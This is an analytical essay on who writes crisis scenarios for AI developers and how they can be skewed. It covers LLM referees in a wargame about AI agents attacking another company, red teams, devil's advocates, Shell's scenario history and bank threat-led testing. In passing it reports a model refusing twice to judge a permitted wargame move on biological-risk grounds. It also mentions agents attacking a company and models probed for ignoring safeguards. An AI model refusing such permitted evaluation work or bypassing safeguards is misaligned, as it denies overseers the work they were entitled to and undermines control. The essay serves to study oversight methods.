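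| Strict climate policy | +2 | −2 |
| Weak public support | −1 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | −1 |

With strict policy and weak support, only a high carbon price is consistent. If the model had scored the effect of strict policy as 0 in both columns, the totals would be −1 and +1, and the method would keep only the low price. The result therefore depends on the scorer's beliefs, even though the arithmetic looks neutral.

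To allow for errors in the scores, Ross and Ross had the model give each one a confidence rating, then ran a simulation 10,000 times that varied the less certain scores more. The model next played ten people with different interests, who compared four of the resulting futures and chose one. In this simulated discussion, an industry representative argued for building electricity grids quickly, a campaigner put more weight on public acceptance and land, and they reached a compromise. The discussion reads like a negotiation, but no one from industry or any campaign took part.

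The simulated experts were told to argue and not to agree too quickly, an instruction that human chairs often forget to give. But all five experts came from the same model and training data. If their errors are almost perfectly correlated, then by the formula for shared errors they are worth little more than one person. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play different experts, and that real experts could step in at any stage.

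One clear advantage of their approach over a human workshop is that a critic can search more than 250,000 words of transcript to see why the model gave any particular score, and can repeat the whole process with another model. An organisation could do this cheaply to learn how much its scenarios depend on their author, by checking which futures appear in only one of the two sets.

### Language models as referees

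A model can also decide what happens after the players move. In *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint from the Long Game Project, Epstein (2026) tested this on an exercise about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Long Game Project also created the exercise, so Epstein was auditing his own organisation's work. The seven roles included the AI developer, its rivals, investigators and a regulator, and their 378 moves came from a fixed script.

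In the exercise, a player proposes an action, gives reasons and states its chance of success. The referee turns this into a target, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides the result. Epstein kept the die rolls the same and changed the referee. For example, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll gained 2, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could choose both numbers, it set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

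He then asked each model to judge the same moves again. In one version the model started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it. In the other it chose the target itself.

| Referee | Results that changed on a second run, starting from the rules | Results that changed when free to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed the results only about three percentage points more often than running the same model twice, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The referee's degree of freedom therefore mattered more than which company built it, at least for consistency.

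The overall success rate hid most of these changes. A panel of four models from different developers reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so total successes rose by only eight. The changes could still affect the exercise's conclusions. A new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine games under the rulebook, but in all nine under the panel. That finding depended on only 15 rulings. The finding that players would adopt a condition for releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings and held in every referee's first run.

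Epstein had no correct answers to compare the rulings with, so he could measure how often they changed but not which were right. He also found that the models on the panel never used the "not sure" option. In 1,511 rulings, their lowest stated confidence was 56%. This could be a problem for Ross and Ross's method, which uses a model's own confidence to set how much its scores vary. If the model is overconfident, the simulation will explore too few futures.

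### Why a developer's model is not independent

An AI developer's own model is not an outside author of a crisis exercise, because the developer trained it, wrote the rules for its behaviour and can change it at any time. Epstein did not record exactly which model versions he used, and he did his second runs six weeks after the first, so some of the changed results may come from changes to the models. Similarly, a model that writes an exercise each year could change between years without the organisers knowing.

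The developer also decides what the model declines to discuss. In an early trial, a model twice refused to judge a move because it seemed to involve a biological risk, and judged it only on the third attempt. No model refused any of the more than 3,400 requests in the main experiment. But European rules require developers to consider biological weapons among other risks, so a refusal could leave out a scenario that a regulator wants.

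Models may also favour writing like their own. Epstein cites earlier research in which models used as judges preferred their own text, and did so more strongly when they were better at recognising it. If one model writes a scenario, plays the company and referees the result, the company's moves could succeed more often for that reason alone. His experiment avoided this by using a fixed script.

None of this shows that a model protects the company that built it. The panel's models came from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, all competitors of the company whose agents had carried out the real attack, and Epstein did not test whether they judged its moves more harshly because it was a rival. Researchers could test for this bias by giving one model two versions of the same crisis, changing only whether the company named is the model's own developer or a rival. They would then compare how often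 the company hides a failure and how often its plans succeed. A model that is free to decide changes around 15% of its own rulings on a second run, so they would have to repeat each version many times before attributing a difference to the name.

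## Do red teams and devil's advocates correct a skewed scenario?

An organisation that distrusts a scenario can keep the author and appoint somebody to criticise the draft. In experiments, groups usually made better decisions when a critic challenged their plan. But none of the experiments below used a skewed scenario. In a real organisation, a lot also depends on who appoints the critic and whether the author has to respond to the criticism. If the criticism doesn't change the draft, it may do harm by making the draft look tested.

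### Three jobs with one name

The term "red team" covers three different jobs, and only one of them directly tests what the author wrote.

In an exercise, a red team may play the adversary, as Van Riper's did in Millennium Challenge 2002. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) calls such a group a "red cell". A red cell mostly takes the scenario as given, but if the organisers let it depart from the script, it can correct the author's idea of how an opponent would behave. Participants in the biosurveillance workshop learned about corrupted data this way, when those playing attackers lost interest in designing a pathogen.

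At an AI developer, "red teaming" usually means probing a model for failures, such as helping with an attack, ignoring its safeguards or disobeying instructions. The results can correct a scenario's factual assumptions. If a draft assumes that a model can't break into a hospital's network, and testers watch it do so, the author has to rewrite the draft. But as with the external tests in the EU Code, a test that finds no failures does not show that the scenarios cover the right dangers.

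The third job is to challenge the draft's assumptions, which is closest to what the UK Ministry of Defence means by a red team. A devil's advocate can do this alone, by arguing against the favoured view whether or not they disagree with it. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 created a post for someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood.

### How to attack a draft

In an invented scenario, an alarm goes off at an AI developer at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday because someone is copying the weights of its best model, the numbers that make the model work. Security staff trace the copying to an employee's stolen password and cut off access within two hours. The thief gets too little of the file to run the model. The scenario's author concludes that the company's response plan works and only needs a faster way to reach the regulator.

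The red team starts by listing the draft's assumptions. Authors state some of them openly, but others are implicit in phrases such as "typically" and "experience has shown", which the UK Ministry of Defence tells reviewers to look for, or in events that the author never thought to question, such as the alarm going off.

Next, the team works backwards from the conclusion to find the assumptions it rests on. For each one, it asks what the evidence is, when the assumption might be false, and what would follow. It then writes the version of the scenario in which that assumption fails. Finally, it records what the author accepted or refused, and why. For the invented draft, the record might look like this:

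| Assumption | Version in which it fails | Does the conclusion survive? | Author's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm detects the copying | A customer finds the model for sale three weeks later | No, because the plan begins with an alarm | Accepted, and used as the new opening |
| The thief is an outsider with a stolen password | An engineer copies the model using her own access | No, because nothing looks wrong to the security staff | Refused: "We trust our engineers" |
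| Someone on duty can cut off access | The alarm sounds at 3 a.m. on Sunday, and the two managers with authority are asleep | No, because the thief finishes copying | Accepted, and a night drill added |
| The regulator answers at once | Nobody answers until the next day | Yes, because the company can contain the theft alone | Refused as minor, and the red team agrees |

The refusal to make the engineer dishonest matters most, because the conclusion depends on it and the author offers no evidence for it. An outsider who saw only the finished scenario would not know that anyone had suggested a dishonest engineer. The record would also help an investigator who suspected that the scenario had been deliberately softened, since it shows who removed a crisis from the draft and when.

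Changing one assumption at a time keeps the work manageable. Four assumptions require four new versions, whereas covering every combination of true and false would require 2⁴ = 16. But the team may miss failures that matter only in combination. For example, a slow regulator is a minor problem if the alarm works, but a serious one if the thieves are already using the model against hospitals.

This procedure also has trouble finding crises that the author left out altogether. A reviewer reading the draft about a stolen model would have no reason to think of agents that attack another company during a test. To find that gap, the red team needs the company's whole list of scenarios and a different technique, the pre-mortem. Reviewers assume that a plan has already failed badly, then work backwards until they reach a decision that the planners controlled. They might imagine that the company's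 agents attacked a hospital through a test environment's network connection, which was open because nobody had the job of checking it. This gives the company a problem it can fix and the author a new scenario.

### What the experiments compared

Researchers have tested formal criticism on business decisions since 1969. In a typical experiment, people read about a company and recommend a strategy for it. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes one in which some people received an expert's analysis and proposal, the traditional form of advice. Others received a treatment based on devil's advocacy or on "dialectical inquiry", a structured debate between opposed plans. A control group received none of these.

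A devil's advocate could criticize a theft scenario by saying only that the alarm might fail. In a structured debate, somebody would have to present a complete rival scenario in which the thieves escape unnoticed, and the group would compare it with the original.

*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) reports that past research showed both methods improved groups' performance compared with expert advice alone. It is less clear which method is better. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support structured debate.

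The two kinds of study differ in their participants as well as their results. Most of the experimental groups consisted of students and had no one leading them as a manager would. The case and field studies involved practising managers, but researchers can rarely tell what those managers would have decided without the debate. I would rely on the experiments for the claim that criticism helps, but I wouldn't use either kind of study to rank the two methods.

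Many of the experiments are also small. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups with a structured debate, but took longer to finish their plans. If about half the groups used each method, a rough calculation suggests that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeded one standard deviation, which is a large effect. A study of this size could easily miss a smaller but useful difference.

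*Uncovering hidden profiles* studies a situation closer to the one inside an AI company. In a hidden-profile task, each member of a group knows different facts, and the best choice becomes clear only when they combine them. A security manager, a lawyer and an engineer planning for a stolen model are in a similar position. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that only talked. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the important facts are harder to bring out.

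### Does the critic have to mean it?

An assigned critic may sound less convincing than someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that varied the critic's sincerity but kept the arguments the same. Participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive, and each learned that two others shared their preference for a low sum. In some groups, another member argued for a high sum, either as a true opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written everybody's arguments in advance. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were original and how many repeated what others had said.

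In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Some groups knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent worked better than assigned dissent. An earlier study had suggested one reason, that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to find more support for what they already believed. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, whereas they can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

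These experiments measured how people think after hearing dissent, not whether a critic finds the mistakes in a document. For some mistakes, the critic's sincerity should hardly matter. If the only two managers who can cut off access are asleep, the company can check that no matter who points it out. Whether a trusted engineer might steal a model is a matter of judgement, so a colleague who truly worries about it would probably make the author think harder than one chosen by lot to raise it.

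A company could therefore ask its staff in confidence who disagrees with a draft before assigning anyone to argue against it. But it can't always find a sincere dissenter, and those who exist may keep quiet to protect their careers. Ellerman (2025) argues in *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations* that an official devil's advocate can collect objections from people who would not risk making them alone. The advocate then presents objections that colleagues really hold, even if the advocate doesn't share them. If the sponsor chooses only people who already disagree, it may replace one skew with the opposite one, as Team B showed.

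### Who appoints the red team, and what may it see?

The experimenters gave every critic a hearing, which organisations often do not. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the department's record with red teams "mixed at best". Its members had served on red teams and said they had rarely received a clear objective. Some teams lost their independence by trying to work out what the sponsor wanted to hear. Others stayed independent but had so little contact with decision-makers that nobody used their work.

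One long-lived exception was a programme the US Navy set up in the early 1970s to find weaknesses in US missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. The team had access to the details of the submarine programme and was free to criticise it. It reported to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who could order corrections. In the invented scenario, the equivalent would be a red team that reports to someone other than the security manager whose plan is being tested. If that manager wrote the team's instructions, the team might examine whether two hours is fast enough without asking what happens if there is no alarm.

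According to Modern Civil Service's *Skills, wargaming and red teaming* (2023), Britain's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge advises the Defence Secretary directly and uses red teams to test strategies before the department carries them out. The minister can therefore hear criticism without relying on the officials who wrote the strategy to pass it on. This helps less if the minister already favours an answer. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that an unscrupulous user can have a red team do a "hatchet job" on a plan.

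An outside body can also appoint the red team. In the 1990s, Congress created a commission on missile threats, led by Donald Rumsfeld, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions. The Defense Science Board thought the commission had perhaps influenced the missile defence programme more than any other outside red team. But Rumsfeld was Secretary of Defense by then, so the Board was praising the work of the man it advised. The Board also did not try to show that the commission had been right.

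How much information a red team should have depends on what it is meant to find. The missile defence agencies gave small groups of young engineers no secret information and asked them to build devices that could defeat American defences. The engineers succeeded several times with commercial software and ordinary tools, and some of their devices worked in flight tests. Because they had no inside knowledge, their work showed what an opponent with modest resources could do, though the Board could not tell whether the programme's managers had learned much from it. To find weaknesses in the design of the defences, a red team had to exchange information continuously with the designers, which the agencies found hard to keep up.

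An AI developer could use both kinds of team. One would attack the draft using only public information, as a thief might. The other would see the alarm settings, the managers' rota and the reports of near misses. It could hardly have written the version set at 3 a.m. on a Sunday without them.

The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a red team of about six, including both experts in the subject and intelligent people who don't know it. Officers from the command that ran Millennium Challenge told the Board that red teams should start before an organisation has committed large sums to an idea and people have staked their egos and careers on it. For a scenario, that means challenging the outline rather than the final script.

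### Can the sponsor ignore it?

Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy tested its plan in a four-day war game. The Defense Science Board recounts that Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they hurt the Japanese side. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond if American carriers appeared on its flank. The reply was vague, and nobody prepared for the possibility, which then happened in the battle. Many officers left the game dissatisfied but did not say so.

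The Board took this account from a 1955 book by two Japanese officers who knew how the battle had ended, so the warning may look clearer than it was at the time. The Board also sorts its historical examples into successes and failures largely by what happened next, which can make good criticism look bad if the plan fails for another reason. But Ugaki's rulings were a problem regardless of the outcome, because a referee's decision can't test a plan if the side that dislikes the decision can cancel it.

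A sponsor must still be able to reject a red team's advice, because red teams make mistakes too. The Board says decision-makers should consider the findings seriously but need not accept them. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for a sponsor who is prepared to act on them. Neither includes a written answer to each finding in its conditions for a good red team, and I think this is the most important omission. Without a written answer, nobody can later tell whether the sponsor rejected a finding after careful thought or because it was inconvenient, as GAO found when the nuclear commissioners removed two weapons without giving a reason. Anthropic comes closer to what is needed by publishing reviewers' unresolved objections.

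### Could a red team make things worse?

A weak test may leave leaders more confident in a bad scenario than no test at all. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that when nobody takes a devil's advocate seriously, the plan appears to have survived a challenge that never really took place. Ellerman describes a "domesticated" devil's advocate who never questions shared assumptions. He adds that other staff may stop criticising because they think it is now somebody else's job. His argument is conceptual, but it fits the finding that assigned dissent can lead people to reinforce their original view.

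The size of the danger depends on how good the red team is. Suppose leaders think there is a 30% chance that a draft leaves out something serious. If a good red team would find such an omission 70% of the time, a clean report from that team should lower the chance to about 11%. If a token red team would find it only 10% of the time, a clean report should lower the chance only to about 28%. Leaders who mistake the token team for a good one will therefore put the risk at about 11% when they should still put it at about 28%.

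This is a strong argument against treating a red team as evidence that a scenario is sound, but a weaker one against having a red team, since groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked. The argument applies most to staff who review their own work. The 2021 British handbook mainly teaches this kind of self-review, because separate red teams take time and money, and Wired-Gov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) shows that officials were still recommending the handbook to all government departments in April 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that structured self-critique is "only as good as the honesty with which it is conducted", but even honest authors can miss what they would rather not see when they have a stake in the result.

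An organisation can estimate how good its red team is by having someone outside the team plant ten gaps in a draft, such as an alarm that nobody monitors at night, and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds only two, its report that the next draft is sound deserves little trust. Even a team that finds all ten may miss a danger that no one in the organisation has thought of, because the test only includes gaps that someone thought to plant.

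## Do outside futurists and scenario workshops widen what gets considered?

An organisation can ask outsiders what it has overlooked before anyone writes a draft. It can consult people from other fields one at a time, or hold a workshop and let the group shape the scenarios. Both approaches bring in new ideas, but the organisers usually choose the participants and write the text, so an idea raised in conversation may be left out.

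The oil company Shell is the standard example of a firm that consulted outside futurists. Its reputation rests on the claim that its planners anticipated the 1973 oil crisis. Much of that story comes from Shell and its former employees, some of whom later sold scenario planning as a service, so it needs checking against documents from the time.

### How Shell began

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that current trends would continue. New oil projects can take longer than six years, so the company began to experiment with studies that looked further ahead. Andersson (2021) writes in *Ghost in a Shell* that two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise in 1967 at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Its director, Herman Kahn, had made his name by arguing that a country could survive a nuclear war.

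The exercise produced two main futures, one in which free trade and market relations brought harmony and another in which protectionism and government control brought growing tension. Shell adapted both to the oil business and renamed the first one Belle Epoque. In Shell's version of the second, governments regulated the industry, and the big oil companies declined and disappeared.

Shell's planners therefore had to think about the end of their own company, which a forecast of steady growth never required. But the two futures tied good outcomes to markets and bad ones to governments, and neither included governments managing oil well or free markets causing harm. The Hudson Institute was run separately from Shell, but it sold its methods to corporations, and Turnbull (2022) notes in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* that Shell was an early client. An outsider with such customers may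 well share their assumptions.

In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes building four scenarios at Shell's French company by crossing two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would open its oil market. He found that combining obvious uncertainties led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. In 1971 Shell's planners tried again, with four scenarios for the whole group. In the first, existing trends continued. In the others, oil-producing governments took three times as much tax, economic growth halved, or demand shifted to coal and nuclear power. Top managers could draw no strategy from the set.

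The planners made more progress when they asked what each oil-producing country would want. They divided a country's reserves by its yearly production to see how many years the reserves would last. In an invented example, a country with 60 billion barrels that produces 2 billion a year has 30 years left, or 15 if its customers persuade it to double production. Such a country might prefer to sell less oil at a higher price, and Wack and his colleagues concluded that Iran would move in that direction.

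This step widened what Shell considered by removing the assumption that producers would pump as much oil as their customers needed. Shell's own staff did this by taking the producers' interests seriously, so it didn't require an outside author.

Wack also included a scenario without surprises in every set, although he thought such futures rarely happened. He expected managers to reject a set in which they could not recognise their own outlook. One scenario in a set of four was therefore used to reassure the audience.

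### "Remarkable people"

Wack worked for Shell, and most of the outsiders he consulted talked with him but did not write for him. He looked for "remarkable people", his term for curious, observant people with unconventional insights. The profile *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* mentions an Iranian physician he visited every year to learn how the man's view of the world was changing. A friend like that could tell him things about Iran that oil forecasts did not include.

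Later writers traced the phrase to George Gurdjieff, a mystic whom Wack had known in Paris during the Second World War. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) quotes an interview in which Wack denied that the phrase had anything to do with mysticism.

At least one outsider wrote a scenario for Shell. In 1966 the chemist James Lovelock described a heavily polluted future in which, according to Turnbull, countries needed more and more energy to fight the effects of pollution that energy use had caused.

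Former Shell planners and their associates turned the search for remarkable people into a business when they founded the Global Business Network, a consultancy, in the late 1980s. In Ross Dawson's *Conversations with scenario thinker and networker extraordinaire Napier Collyns*, Collyns, one of the founders, recalls that they assembled a group of outsiders whom at least one of them already knew. People chosen this way can come from many professions and still agree about most things.

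A study from the Stanford Research Institute, a Californian organisation that Wack and Newland also visited, shows how much a varied group can miss. For *Changing Images of Man* (1974), the institute drew on the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the microbiologist René Dubos and more than twenty others. The aim was to rethink the beliefs behind industrial society, but Fosbrook points out that the study hardly engaged with gender or race.

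An organisation can roughly estimate how many dangers its outsiders have missed by asking two of them to list dangers separately. Suppose one lists 20 dangers, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second outsider found half of the dangers on the first one's list. If that outsider also found half of all the dangers there are, the total is 30. Together the two lists contain 25, so about five are still missing. Biologists use the same reasoning to count fish in a lake. The estimated total will be too low if the two outsiders think alike, because their lists will overlap more.

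Shell's publicity does not show whether outsiders changed its decisions. A promotional page quotes the *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford saying that meeting people from other fields enriched his writing, which is a benefit to him as a guest. In Shell's anniversary book (Shell, 2013), its head of scenarios says that scenarios help people see future prospects more clearly, but he was praising his own department's product.

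### Did Shell foresee the oil crisis?

In 2003, the journalist Art Kleiner wrote in the business magazine strategy+business that Shell had clearly seen the energy crisis in 1972. Wack's papers and British government archives, which Turnbull used, support part of this account. They show that a presentation in June 1971 did little to move Shell's executives. In September 1972, Wack warned senior managers of an approaching "major discontinuity" in the oil market. He expected a gap in supply around 1975, when the oil exporters' organisation, OPEC, planned to meet. The embargo began in October 1973, so Shell had about a year's warning but expected the trouble two years later than it came.

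Wack had help producing the warning. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), his colleagues Newland and Henk Alkema prepared the first oil-price scenarios, which senior executives had received by mid-1971. Andersson also mentions a 1967 study in which BP foresaw OPEC limiting the supply of oil, and Turnbull notes that other companies warned governments about shortages. So an oil company could see that a crisis might come without scenarios or remarkable people.

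Historians disagree about whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. Fosbrook examined the first accounts published by Shell's own staff, a 1979 article by two of its energy economists and a 1980 article by a managing director. Both present scenarios as a practical way to handle uncertainty, and neither mentions Wack. The story of Wack as a visionary planner came later, in a 1989 article by Kleiner. Kleiner repeated it in his own book and, according to Fosbrook, ghostwrote three other management books that praised Shell's scenarios. A reader of all four books might think that four authors had reached the same conclusion.

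Fosbrook also cites two former Shell insiders, who admitted that the evidence linking the scenarios to the company's strategy was "circumstantial, at best". They reported that Shell had nearly closed the scenario department at least three times. Some other former employees thought the department's insights were no better than what they could read in a newspaper.

Turnbull accepts that publicity inflated Wack's reputation, but argues that the scenarios did affect the company. Executives were most interested in the crisis scenario and decided to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. Wack and his colleagues were visiting those governments in October 1973, shortly before the embargo.

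Turnbull describes the executives warming to the crisis scenario at a retreat in a monastery in Lurs, in southern France, and appears to place it before September 1972. But Fosbrook dates a retreat at Lurs to May 1974, after the embargo. There may have been two retreats. If only the 1974 retreat took place, it can't explain warnings that Shell gave in 1973.

The content of the warnings is better documented. Although Shell sold oil, it advised governments to save energy because it feared that countries short of oil would adopt extreme policies, such as taking over oil companies. If importing countries could show that they had alternatives, the exporters would lose some of their power, and Shell would face less risk of nationalisation. The scenario gave governments a danger and a remedy to consider, and the remedy also protected Shell. The warning could be both useful and self-serving, as could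 a secure AI developer's warning about careless rivals.

This makes the two historians' accounts easier to reconcile. Turnbull has good evidence that the scenarios influenced Shell's lobbying, while Fosbrook mainly doubts that they improved its strategy or profits.

The introduction to Wack's 1985 article credits Shell with another success in 1981, when it sold its surplus oil before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling after war broke out between Iran and Iraq. A fair assessment would also count the failures. In *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, Vecchiato (2019) followed Shell's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016 and found that the company's scenarios had missed some major developments.

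### The future that Shell's scenarios left out

The most serious omission was the environmental effect of burning fossil fuels, Shell's own product. Andersson found almost nothing about it in the scenario archives and concluded that the planners did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide in the atmosphere until the late 1980s. Shell had consulted Lovelock, an outsider with an unusual view, and he wrote about pollution from energy use for the company in 1966, but that did not keep the subject in its later scenarios.

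The archives do not show why. Shell's planners may have thought OPEC and nationalisation were more urgent, or they may have avoided a subject that called the whole business into question. Andersson did not find enough evidence to say whether Shell tried to counter early warnings about the climate, as some other oil companies did.

The archives are also incomplete. In a confidential 1988 report on greenhouse gases, Shell's planning department accepted that the industry had a part to play but argued that it should not bear the whole burden. That report is not in the scenario archives, so staff may have discussed other awkward subjects in restricted documents too. A historian who reads only the scenarios would underestimate what the company knew.

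The oil shock and climate change also differed in what they implied about Shell. In 1973 the company could point to the oil-producing countries as the source of the problem, and it gained by raising the alarm. In a climate scenario, the source would have been Shell's main product and its customers. Outside "remarkable people" can raise such a subject, but the planners still decide whether to write about it.

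### What can people in a workshop change?

A workshop can give more people a say, including those who would have to live with the results. Andersson describes a 1979 document in which Shell's planners recommended involving local people early in large industrial projects, so that residents would feel they were creating their own future. One stated goal was to find out where the company could overcome resistance. If a company has already decided to drill, residents can discuss noise, jobs and safety without getting to consider a future without drilling.

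Persson, Amann and colleagues, in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, tried to give workshop participants more control over the text of the scenarios. They point out that in an ordinary workshop, participants supply ideas and later receive scenarios written by experts, without seeing how the experts produced them. Their workshop was for managers of a municipal energy and waste company in Sweden, who wanted to plan a future recycling system.

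Ten managers worked in two groups. Each group discussed one of two scenarios that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT. It then chose one option for each of seven themes, such as how much people reuse products and who handles the waste. Five themes had two options and two had three, so the managers could have made 2⁵ × 3² = 288 scenarios. A facilitator turned each group's choices into instructions for ChatGPT, refined the drafts with further instructions, and brought the results back for the managers to discuss.

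| Theme | "EU's most sustainable circular city" | "Tough match" | Option that neither group chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials in products | More complex | More complex | Cleaner and simpler |
| Reuse | Increases | Increases | Stays limited |
| Sorting waste at source | Simpler | More complex | None |
| Digital tracking | Most products | Most products | Few products |
| Recycling | As much as possible | As much as possible | Burning most waste for energy |
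| Who handles most waste | Public sector | Producers and private firms | Individuals |
| Energy | Plentiful and cheap | Uncertain, with volatile prices | Scarce and expensive |

The groups made the same choice on four of the seven themes. In both scenarios, people reuse more, tracking works, and the city recycles as much as it can. Neither group wrote about a city that still burns most of its waste, although that was an option and a company that runs a recycling system clearly needs to prepare for it. The managers may have felt that one of the prepared scenarios, "Waiting for action", already covered that future, so their choices are not clear evidence of wishful thinking. But they show that a group with hundreds of combinations available can still choose two that succeed in the same ways.

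The managers did not control the writing either. They were listening to a presentation while ChatGPT produced the drafts. The published instructions to ChatGPT contain eight conditions for one scenario and nine for the other, although the managers had only seven themes to choose from. Somebody added conditions about the supply of materials and the demand for recycled ones, and the managers had little chance to notice how much difference these made.

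Persson and colleagues surveyed the participants afterwards about what they remembered, whether they felt they owned the scenarios, and which scenario best captured the future. They wanted to know whether participants would favour the scenarios they had helped to create. They were right to check, because managers who feel that a scenario is theirs may be more willing to act on it but less willing to consider others. The survey could not show whether the managers considered a wider range of futures than they would have with human writers, because no comparison group worked with human writers.

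### When everyone has to agree

A workshop that must agree on a set of scenarios can lose the ones that make somebody uncomfortable. If any of twelve participants can veto a scenario, and each has a 10% chance of objecting, the scenario survives 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If it describes a failure by one participant's own organisation, and that person's chance of objecting rises to 90%, it survives only about 3% of the time.

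A majority vote would prevent one embarrassed participant from removing a scenario. But the majority could still reject a scenario that only two participants knew enough to take seriously.

Wack took a very different approach at Lurs. According to Turnbull, Wack and Newland deliberately frustrated Shell's executives for four or five days, until the tension reached a breaking point and the executives became open to the scenarios' logic. Turnbull compares this to the methods of a cult. It did get busy people to think about an unwelcome future, but they may have accepted the scenarios because they were exhausted, not because they had seen better evidence.

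Kleiner reported in strategy+business that by 2003 some practitioners felt scenario planning had turned into a pleasant three- or four-day workshop, after which people went back to business as usual.

### Violet teaming

At their workshop on AI for biosurveillance, Batalis and colleagues tried to make uncomfortable possibilities easier to discuss, using an approach they call violet teaming. It combines red teaming, blue teaming (the search for ways to fix weaknesses) and attention to how people and institutions would use the technology. It does not require a working system to test, so it can cover technology that does not exist yet.

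The organisers wrote the roles and constraints, but the participants invented the technology. They worked in groups of four or five, which mixed scientists with policy and security experts where possible. In the first session, each group proposed an AI capability for detecting germs, and it kept that capability in later sessions when it played the attackers and then the officials.

This arrangement made the participants criticise their own ideas. Batalis and colleagues thought people were more candid about misuse because they knew from the start that they would later have a chance to solve the problems. In several cases, a group revised an earlier proposal because of what it learned in a later session.

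The mix of people also produced at least one solution that a purely technical review might have missed. One group imagined an attacker hacking the system to display a false laboratory result. Better cybersecurity would reduce that risk but could not remove it, so the group suggested that officials call the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences.

But the sequence also made participants unlikely to conclude that the government should abandon a technology. They first identified a valuable technology and, in the last session, worked on how to put it into use. Whether to abandon it was not on the agenda of any session. Batalis and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it keeps people working on solutions. They recommend the method especially for technologies that are in clear demand whatever the risks. For a technology that a government might still decide not to build,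 the same sequence would leave out an important option.

The choice of participants narrowed the discussion too. They included government employees and contractors who used biosurveillance systems or helped to run them, and who could correct unrealistic ideas. None of the categories of experts represented the people whose samples such a system would monitor. A patient or a privacy campaigner might have worried more about what officials would do with true alarms than about false ones.

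Batalis and colleagues say that their design advice is not a systematic evaluation of scenario methods, and that results are likely to vary with the topic, the experts and the scenario. The organisers also moderated the groups and recorded the discussions, and Alexander Titus, who had co-written a 2023 paper proposing violet teaming, gave them input on the design. The organisers could test whether the sequence itself helps by giving some groups all three sessions and others only the session on misuse. Judges who did not know which sessions each group had done would then count the realistic dangers each group found.

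## How can insiders and outsiders share the writing?

Insiders know where their organisation is weak, but they may not want a scenario to show it. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union deal with this by dividing the work. In a threat-led test, an outside company studies the criminals and foreign states that might attack a particular bank, and writes scenarios about them. The bank supplies facts, and a public authority checks the scenarios. Hired attackers then carry them out on the bank's live systems.

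The Bank of England has used such tests, under the name CBEST, since 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar framework called TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires large banks to undergo the tests. They must do so at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). Only the Act and its technical standards are legally binding, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU, according to ECB guidance (2025).

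### One British test

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* describes how a regulator and a bank plan a security test together. After the regulator writes to request a test, the bank has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. The regulator then chooses which services the attackers will target, such as customer payments. The bank proposes the computer systems behind each service and gives its reasons, and the two sides agree on what the attackers should try to do, such as altering payment records.

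A few senior staff at the bank being tested form a control group to manage the test. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* specifies that no other staff may know about the test, and that the bank needs the regulator's approval to add or remove members of the group. The control group sits at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, so if the bank's defenders notice the attack and raise the alarm, it reaches someone who knows it is a test.

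The bank hires two types of outside service, both of which need accreditation. The first gathers intelligence and writes the scenarios, which takes about ten weeks. Its staff look for leaked passwords, exposed servers and anything else an attacker could find. A real attacker might spend months on this and break the law, so the bank compensates by giving the staff an overview of its systems and details of recent attacks. The scenarios therefore draw on insiders' knowledge, but outsiders decide how to use it.

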